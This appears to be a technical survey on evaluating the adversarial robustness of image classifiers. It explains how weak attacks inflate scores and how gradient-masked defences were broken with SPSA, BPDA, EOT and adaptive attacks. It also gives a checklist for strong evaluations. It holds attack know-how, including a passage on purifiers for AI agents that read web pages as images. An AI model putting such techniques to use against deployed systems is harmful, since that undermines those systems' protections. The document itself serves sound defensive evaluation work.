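A model can score higher on robust accuracy because it is more robust or because the attack was worse at finding adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues formalised this argument in 2018, then broke four published defences that had scored well against weaker attacks.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Write R(θ) for a model's adversarial risk, the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. Evaluators can only estimate it, by running an attack f and averaging the loss on the images it returns:

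$$\hat R(\theta,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, f(\theta,x,y),\, y)\big]$$

Uesato and colleagues call this average a surrogate for the true risk. An ordinary test loss is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors average out over many samples. The surrogate can only err on the low side, and the size of the shortfall is the obscurity introduced earlier:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta,f)$$

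A change to the model can therefore improve the surrogate by lowering the true risk or by raising the obscurity. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. Suppose a model with a true robust accuracy of 45% scores 60% under some attack. A new component might lower true robust accuracy to 40% but hide so many errors from the attack that the published score rises to 75%.

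Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a second attack can give a lower bound on it. If accuracy is 75% under the first attack and 10% under the second, the model's obscurity to the first is at least 65 points. Uesato and colleagues say that people can often predict obscurity before running an attack, by asking whether it would find adversarial examples if they existed. An attack computed on an undefended network and transferred to a defended one usually fails this test, because the two networks need not share weaknesses.

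Obscurity can lead to an inflated score, a reversed ranking or a false explanation. An inflated score is an error about one model. A ranking can survive inflation if every model's score rises by the same amount. It reverses when the inflation differs by more than the models do. For defences A and B with true accuracies a and obscurities o, the weaker defence A comes out ahead when

$$o_A - o_B \;>\; a_B - a_A \;>\; 0$$

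When researchers credit a property of a defence for robustness the defence doesn't have, their false explanation can do damage for longer than a wrong number, because others may build new defences on the same idea.

### Searching without gradients

To measure obscurity, Uesato and colleagues needed an attack that still works when gradients are missing or misleading. They used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates slopes by running the network on pairs of nearby images. Write J for the lead of the correct class's score over the next-highest score, which the attack tries to lower. For each estimate, the program draws random vectors v₁ to vₙ whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and computes

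$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+c\,v_i)-J(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\; v_i$$

where c is a small probe distance. It then takes a step against ĝ and returns to the allowed region, as PGD does. Suppose there are two coordinates and the true slopes are (3, 1). The vector (1, 1) measures a combined slope of 4 and contributes (4, 4). The vector (1, −1) measures 2 and contributes (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the correct answer.

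The probe distance lets SPSA measure the slope across small distortions in the loss. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the loss was 1 + 3d apart from a tiny ripple around d = 0 that made FGSM step in the wrong direction. If the ripple is narrower than the probe distance of 0.01, SPSA compares losses of 1.03 at d = 0.01 and 0.97 at d = -0.01 and recovers the slope of 3. SPSA needs many forward passes, which makes it orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack on an ordinary network.

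The table gives Uesato and colleagues' results. The radius is 2/255 for the three ImageNet defences and 8/255 for the two on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Weaker test | Accuracy | Stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transferred PGD | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Attack on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradient steps over fresh random patterns | About 1% |
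| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Transferred attack | 75% | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | About 10% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification, won a defence competition against more than 100 attacks, all designed without knowledge of the defence. PGD, an existing attack, later broke it, because the denoiser and classifier together form one differentiable network that PGD can attack directly.

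Adversarial training is the exception in the table. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against it, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but it is useful because they searched for hidden weaknesses using a different method.

### Tests that take one step

Some early evaluations used only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point to a min-max defence whose developers reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if the dataset has ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. At least 60 of the 70 points therefore come from the weakness of the attack.

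FGSM can't produce the grey image. It moves each colour value with a non-zero slope by 0.7 and clips the result, so every such value ends at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above. Mid-grey (0.5) is inside the allowed region, but a full-size step never lands on it.

Stochastic activation pruning failed for a different reason. This defence switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, and its developers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one gradient reflects only one random selection, while the next run uses another. They averaged ten gradients at every step of an iterative attack and fixed a numerical overflow in the gradient calculation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a radius of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Because they made these changes together,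 the result doesn't show how much the extra steps alone contributed.

### Iterative attacks with useless gradients

By 2018, most developers tested their defences with iterative attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking built into their design. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's limits on the attacker.

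They used two main techniques. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles random defences by averaging gradients over many random draws. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps with no useful gradient. If a preprocessor p returns an image close to its input, the attack runs p as normal on the forward pass but treats it as the identity on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x f(p(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=p(x)}$$

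BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a reported 46% to 9%, and EOT reduced that of random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0%. The developers of random resizing had called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Uesato and colleagues independently broke the same two defences, so these results are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one attack program.

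Thermometer encoding led to all three kinds of wrong conclusion. It replaces each colour value with a row of on-off digits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers thought that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that the abrupt switches between digits would break this linearity. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 under an iterative attack designed for it, while adversarial training alone reaches 47%.

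Athalye and colleagues replaced the switches with smooth ramps on the backward pass, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. An encoded network without adversarial training scored 50% under the original attack and 0% under the new one, no better than an undefended network. The encoding had disrupted the attacker's gradients without removing the vulnerability. It had also made adversarial training less effective, because the network learned to resist only the weak attack that supplied its training examples.

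In a result that had already been published, adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack did, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. Such signs don't always appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences which inject noise can pass the usual checks even when their scores result from masking.

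### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

After these failures, developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one using only known techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

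One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units are in the top k, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this component had scored 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

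That attack needs two million gradients per image, so the defence does force attackers to use more computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count as robustness, since an attacker can still fool the model even if it takes ten times as long. As with thermometer encoding, the added component made the model less robust than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

An ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack. Its code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in succession, which made its gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

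The original paper also included a plot of accuracy against radius that was good evidence of gradient masking. The paper presented it as "crucial evidence" that the defence did *not* rely on masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the radius grew. But the plot showed nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where an attack can turn any image uniform grey. A competent attack could not leave accuracy that high on ten classes.

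Some evaluations also used too few attack steps. An ensemble trained for diverse predictions had scored 30.4% at a radius of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. The ensemble's developers had used ten PGD steps of ε/10, too few to cross the region from many random starts. In their tests, the basic iterative method, which starts at the clean image, was often a stronger attack than PGD. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks had not converged.

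### When more PGD steps don't correct the ranking

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, partly because PGD can fail when its step size or loss function is badly chosen. They re-tested over 50 published models and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

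The FastAT Benchmark contains a clear reversal. It compares free training with SSAT, the one-step method of Kim and colleagues that picks a separate step size for each image. Pan and Yao report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | SSAT | Free training | SSAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.40% | 49.32% | +3.08 |
| PGD-20 | 51.70% | 48.92% | +2.78 |
| PGD-50 | 51.46% | 48.83% | +2.63 |
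| AutoAttack | 38.33% | 44.34% | −6.01 |

Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50 reduces SSAT's lead over free training by less than half a point. Anyone checking whether PGD had converged would conclude that it had, and would choose the wrong method. AutoAttack removes another 13.1 points from SSAT but only 4.5 from free training. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. CR Attack, another attack in the benchmark, gives almost the same figures as AutoAttack (38.32% for SSAT and 44.32% for free training), so the drop is probably not caused by a bug in AutoAttack.

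SSAT also scores higher than PGD training without weight averaging under PGD-50 (51.46% to 46.31%) but lower under AutoAttack (38.33% to 44.33%). At the top of the table, LIET leads PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, SSAT is behind free training under both attacks, so PGD-50 ranks those two methods correctly.

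A reversed ranking is harder to prove than an inflated score. One successful attack is enough to show that SSAT's 51.46% was too high. The stronger attack also gives a better estimate of the ranking, but it doesn't settle it, because 38.33% and 44.34% are both upper bounds and a still stronger attack might in principle lower free training's score more than SSAT's.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

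Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced extreme gradient masking with ordinary components. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD examples, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. With the denoiser, a ResNet-18 kept its 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scored 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts, compared with 0% without the denoiser.

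The denoiser barely changes the image, so an attacker can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Ten PGD steps using this approximation reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas fifty steps along the true gradient had hardly lowered it.

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left this model at 75%, but its gradient-free attack cut accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then disabled that attack by combining three such models and picking one at random for each query. The random choice probably works because a gradient-free attack has to compare outputs from successive queries. For the next experiment they used classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training at different radii, and tested the ensembles on 500 images at radius 8/255:

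| Radius used to train the classifiers | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The 90.8% figure is 17 points above the top entry on RobustBench, although that leaderboard doesn't accept randomised models. AutoAttack also ranks the three ensembles in the opposite order from the adaptive attack, though its first two scores are within sampling error of each other.

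Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack carefully, using its version for randomised models, which averages gradients over random draws, and adding the gradient-free attack. The adaptive attack reuses AutoAttack's improved form of PGD. It makes adversarial examples on the classifier without its denoiser and passes them to the full ensemble. The search algorithm was already strong enough, but it had been using the wrong gradients.

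A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed in the same year. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads predictions from several layers of the network and merges them with a rule called CrossMax, which involves sorting and taking maxima. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked it in stages at radius 8/255, with 100 test images from each dataset. Each row after the second adds one more technique:

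| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further PGD steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Restarts of these further steps | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack here, probably because 500 steps average out some of the defence's randomness. The largest gain before the restarts came from removing CrossMax from the network under attack. To choose that change, someone had to read the defence and guess which part was degrading the gradients. A standard package can't be expected to do this, which is why Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

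### Purifiers and other re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent re-tests have concentrated on purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the main model. Many use a diffusion model, a generative network that adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step. BPDA with an identity backward pass defeated JPEG compression, but it is a weak attack against diffusion purifiers and can make them look more robust than they are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG and blurring leave a clean image almost unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially. The identity is therefore a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier.

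The alternative is to compute the exact gradient through every denoising step, but this takes so much compute that evaluators are tempted to stop the attack early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) checks the effect of stopping early on 20 web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents read as images. Its main test already used exact gradients and averaged over the purifier's noise. Extending the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart with an improved form of PGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. The second figure is uncertain because the test used so few pages, and its interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points. If the difference is real, the shorter attack favoured the second purifier by about 12 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

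*TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. Both fell to 0.0%. This refutes any broad claim that purification removes adversarial changes, but it doesn't refute the purifiers' scores at radius 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks without capping the change to each colour value. The purifier that *TARO* proposes remained much more robust in the same test, but each trial used 64 images, and other researchers have yet to attack it.

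Sometimes an attack is weak because of the evaluator's software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame many unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal compute budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations under the same conditions, since two implementations of the same attack may differ in strength.

Adversarial training has held up better in these re-tests than other empirical defences. Athalye and colleagues tested two defences that relied on it alone, and could not lower the accuracy of either below the claimed figure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in experiments, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and gives little protection against kinds of attack not used in training.

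### Explanations that fail with the score

Many false explanations of adversarial examples mistake a property of the tested attack for a property of adversarial examples in general. PixelDefend argued that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions that a model of natural images considers improbable. Uesato and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary PGD examples. A probability threshold that rejected 1% of natural images caught 99.7% of the PGD examples. When they added the image's probability to the attack's objective, the new adversarial examples were more probable than the originals, and the same threshold caught none of them.

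A detector called The Odds Are Odd assumed that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise, and it reportedly caught 71.4% of them on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that attacks that seek the smallest successful change stop close to a class boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. PGD goes well past the boundary and produces abnormally confident predictions. The detector's statistic detects both kinds of example. To evade the detector, Tramèr and colleagues directed PGD to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. The detector then caught 0%, and every attack still fooled the classifier.

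Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a more persuasive argument for its defence. Starting with a blank image and following the defended model's gradients towards "cat" produces cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, so the paper took the images as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues showed that such gradients don't guarantee robustness, since a model with 3.5% robust accuracy had them too. The images are still useful for visualising what the network has learned.

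*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes at each location in an image. It finds that they rarely undo the attack and restore something close to the original image, even though one would expect them to. More often they smooth or redirect the change, so that many locations respond in one consistent direction. An attacker may be able to learn and exploit this consistent response.

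The same mistake has appeared in privacy research. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct training data from a trained model. Earlier work had found that models better protected against this attack tended to be less robust to adversarial examples, but some newer privacy defences seemed to escape this tradeoff. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that evaluators had tested these defences using attacks with fixed methods and settings, although the defences alter the gradients those attacks follow. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more private information. With adapted attacks and a better measure of leakage, robustness again predicted leakage well, even for defences that earlier researchers had identified as exceptions.

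## Running an evaluation with a strong enough attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues set out a procedure for making an attack strong enough that its failure is good evidence of robustness, and later researchers have automated parts of it. A practical approach is to start with the attacks that need the least compute, so that the more demanding ones run only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

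### State the threat model

A claim of robustness is testable only if it comes with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the attacker aims for any wrong label, knows the whole model including its weights, and can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if it can easily be replaced and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. New random numbers drawn for each prediction qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

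The threat model shouldn't limit the attacker's computation to a convenient amount. Few realistic attackers could afford 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### Run FGSM as a check, then PGD until accuracy stops falling

FGSM comes first because it sets a figure that every later attack should beat. It says little about robustness on its own.

PGD comes next, with more steps and restarts added until no further images fail. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to test whether the attack has converged, and cite work in which ten random starting points were enough. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at radius 8/255, they expect most attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence needed a million.

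The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues from the earlier comparison of compute costs shows how the figure falls. Clean accuracy is 98.8%, and the radius is 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, targeted at a wrong class | 92.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps, loss based on the gap between class scores | 94.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |
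| Transferred from a second copy: PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 95.7% |
| Transferred from a different architecture: FGSM | 95.4% |

Replacing FGSM with 40-step PGD exposes failures on another 2.4% of the images. More steps and restarts expose failures on a further 3.9%, so stopping at the first PGD result would have missed about two-fifths of the failures that the strongest attack in the table finds. Even that attack may not have converged, since going from 40 steps to 100 with 20 starts still lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 89.3%.

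Running PGD for too few steps can hide a model's complete failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested an ensemble that its developers had evaluated with ten PGD steps. On 100 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 48% under the original attack and 0% under an attack with 100 steps.

### Change the loss function

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds only if another class becomes more probable. With three classes, if the correct one has probability 0.34 and the others have 0.33 each, the loss is 1.08 and the prediction is right. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and the others have 0.59 and 0.01, the loss is only 0.92, but the prediction is wrong. Maximising cross-entropy would therefore select the first case over the second, even though only the second is misclassified.

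Tramèr and colleagues recommend a *consistent* loss, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. One candidate is the gap between the best wrong class and the correct class, using the scores z that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$L_{\text{gap}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the network gets the image wrong.

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its predictions, but it can stop PGD completely. For example, if the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, that class has probability 0.87. After multiplication the scores are 500, 300 and 100, and the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. Single-precision arithmetic rounds these to zero, which makes the gradient exactly zero. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient,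 it can still move the input when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is zero.

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is −2/4 = −0.5 for the scores 5, 3 and 1, and −200/400 = −0.5 for 500, 300 and 100. The scale cancels, and so does any constant added to every score. The simple score gap changes with the scale, so an extreme scale could still cause trouble.

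One CIFAR-10 defence had scores so large that almost every coordinate of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Its accuracy under an improved form of PGD was 79.67% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 41.16% when it used a targeted version of the DLR loss. Across 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. Improving the choice of step size with cross-entropy lowered the average by less than a percentage point, so an evaluator with limited time should probably try another loss before tuning the step size.

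No single attack loss works best against every defence. Against defensive distillation, which saturates the network's last layer, Pintor and colleagues measured 99% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used DLR. Against a defence that detects adversarial examples, cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 3%, but DLR lowered it only to 68%.

Running a targeted attack once against each likely wrong class often finds more failures than an untargeted attack, because each run has a clearer direction to follow. This happens even though causing any error is in principle easier than causing a particular one.

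### Add attacks that use no gradients

More PGD won't help much if the model's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend at least one attack that uses only the model's scores, such as SPSA, and one that uses only its predicted labels. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the class boundary towards the original. A defence has fewer ways to disrupt this attack by accident, but label-only attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

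Another way to test for the same problem is to use examples transferred from a similar model. The undefended version of the same network, trained on the same data, is a good source. A random search is also worth running on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand points for each. Running the basic iterative method as well as PGD is much less useful, since the two differ only in their starting point.

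On the MNIST network, a gradient-free attack found failures that PGD had missed. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Croce and Hein used it on the public version of the network, which has 98.53% clean accuracy and a previously reported robust accuracy of 89.62%. Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, while a single run of their improved PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. A gradient-free attack shouldn't outperform a gradient-based one, so this suggests mild gradient masking, perhaps from the pixel thresholds in the network's first layer.

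### Count the worst case for each image

An attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, so robust accuracy should count only the images that withstand every attack. Suppose that one attack breaks 480 of 1,000 images and another breaks 500, which leaves 52% and 50% accuracy when they are listed separately. If both attacks break the same 440 images, the first alone breaks 40 and the second alone breaks 60, then 540 images fall to at least one attack. Robust accuracy is therefore 46%, rather than the 50% measured with the second attack alone.

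In general, let s be 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 if it doesn't. For N images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_a s_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{i,a}$$

The left side is the figure to report, and the right side is the result of the best single attack. The evaluator can't calculate the difference between them from each attack's total alone. Two attacks that break 480 and 500 images could together break anywhere from 500 to 980, so the evaluator has to save each attack's result for every image.

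In Croce and Hein's tests of bilateral adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 defence, four attacks individually left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% accuracy. Only 29.35% of images were classified correctly under all four, almost two points below the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Even the two weakest attacks could have lowered the combined figure by fooling the model on images that the others missed.

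Counting this way also lets an evaluator rank two defences when defence A does better under one attack and defence B does better under another. The evaluator runs both attacks on each defence and compares the shares of images that each defence classifies correctly under both attacks.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack packages much of this procedure with fixed settings. It combines four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

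1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It runs once for 100 steps.
2. **APGD with the targeted DLR loss** runs for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. **FAB**, also aimed at nine classes, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It succeeds if that change lies within the radius.
4. **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

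Momentum means that each APGD step combines the new signed step, with a weight of 0.75, with the previous movement, with a weight of 0.25. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. In a 100-step run, the program reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
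- The highest loss so far hasn't improved since the last review, and the step size didn't change at that review.

After the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Early long steps explore the region, and later short ones refine the result.

The curved loss d − 5d² from earlier shows why this helps. With a fixed step of 0.3, PGD kept jumping between d = 0 and d = 0.3. Only half its steps raised the loss, so the first condition would halve the step. If we ignore momentum, the best loss rises to 0.0375 with a step of 0.15, to 0.0469 with 0.075 and to 0.0492 with 0.0375, approaching the true maximum of 0.05.

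AutoAttack takes little time on weak models because it drops each image once an attack succeeds on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted forward and backward passes separately and found that AutoAttack used 192 passes on a CIFAR-10 model with no robustness and 6,691 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings make results comparable but also prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence.

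### Design an attack for the defence

Tramèr and colleagues start an adaptive attack by reading the defence's paper and code and guessing why standard attacks might fail. They then look for the simplest change that would make gradient descent work, test it and revise the guess. They include the whole defence in the attack where possible, and add loss terms only if simpler attacks fail.

Complicated defences often depend on one component. One generative classifier combined four loss terms for each class and also rejected suspicious inputs. Its developers attacked all of these parts at once, but the attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues found that a single term largely determined the class scores, so they attacked that term. They also made the scores resemble those of ordinary images to get past the rejection step. Their attack cut accuracy to 1% at radius 8/255.

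Another defence trained its network to place each image's output near a fixed target point for its class. Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking such a network. An attack that instead optimised the distances to the target points cut accuracy below 0.5%.

An adaptive attack can itself be faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it on a model known to be weak, because an attack that fails there can't be used to judge the new defence. Evaluators should also remove the protective components and check that the remaining model is easy to break. For a randomised defence, they can fix the random numbers, get the attack to work, and then restore the randomness.

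### Diagnostic checks

A perfect search would never produce some results, so they point to a fault in the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed several in 2018. The table combines their list with checks from Carlini and colleagues and from Pintor and colleagues.

| Observation | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | PGD is stuck because of its step size or masked gradients | Plot the loss at every step and try smaller steps |
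| Transferred or gradient-free examples beat direct ones | The gradients are masked | Study the images where this happens and attack a smoother version of the defence |
| Random search finds examples that PGD missed | PGD is searching badly | Fix PGD before trusting its results |
| Accuracy rises with the radius | The attack fails at larger radii | Retune it, and reuse examples from smaller radii |
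| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large radius | The attack is stuck or has a bug | Change the loss or the starting point |
| Loss is still rising at the last step | The search hasn't converged | Use more steps or longer ones |
| An earlier step succeeded but the final image doesn't | The program returns the last point | Keep the best point |
| The gradient is zero or causes an error | A component has saturated or has no derivative | Attack the scores directly or use BPDA |
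| A tiny change to the image moves the loss a lot | The defence is random or its loss is very rough | Average gradients over many draws |

A very large radius works as a test of the attack because the correct result is known. At radius 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. With no limit on the radius, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should be zero.

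Pintor and colleagues turned the check on the final steps into a number. Let B_t be the highest loss reached by step t of an n-step attack. They treat the search as unfinished if

$$\frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0} \ge 0.01$$

If the best loss rose from 0.5 to 2.5 over the whole run and was 2.4 ten steps before the end, the last ten steps produced 0.1 of the 2.0 increase, or 5%. The attack therefore needs more steps.

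They also found that PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this discarded successful examples for 33% of the images.

A warning doesn't always mean the robustness figure is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues tested six robust models. Unlimited attacks failed on some images for every model, and they called those evaluations unreliable. Five of the six came from RobustBench, where no entry from the papers behind those models has a best known accuracy more than 0.1 points below its AutoAttack score. The attacks may get stuck at huge radii and still work well at 8/255, although a better attack could yet show that the warnings were correct.

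*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test of attack strength. It converts the defended model into a two-class classifier for which every test image has an adversarial example, then counts how often the attack finds one. The original attack on one published defence succeeded only 4% of the time. Freezing certain layers properly and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised this to 100%. Some evaluations that later proved too weak also passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an attack is good.

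### What a report should state

A reader can't judge a robust accuracy figure without knowing how hard the evaluator searched. A useful report includes:

- the threat model, with the exact radius (some papers use 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255)
- clean accuracy and, for a defence that rejects inputs, how many ordinary images it rejects
- the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them
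- each attack's loss, steps, step size, starting points and restarts, and how the evaluator chose these settings
- the share of images that survived every attack
- a curve of accuracy against radius, continued until accuracy reaches zero
- the adaptive attacks tried and the reasons for choosing them
- the results of separate training runs
- code and the weights of the model tested.

Plotting accuracy against perturbation size can reveal a weakness that testing at only one size can miss. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply just beyond the training radius of 0.3, possibly because its pixel thresholds are tuned to that value.

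Small changes to a standard test also affect its results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports these changes and estimates that its figures are about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. With 2,500 images, the standard error is also about 0.9 points at 70% accuracy. A reader who knew only that the paper used AutoAttack could mistake the easier test or sampling error for an improvement in robustness.

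Each training run needs its own evaluation with a strong attack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the standard deviation across three CIFAR-10 networks trained with ELLE was 3.46 points under PGD-10 and 25.27 under AutoAttack. Most of the difference between the runs was visible only under the stronger attack.

Releasing a defence's code saves other researchers a great deal of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

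### Leaderboards and their critics

RobustBench tests every model with the same version of AutoAttack and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to make a prediction, since these techniques often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. Each entry shows the AutoAttack score beside the best known robust accuracy, which is the lower of the two when they differ.

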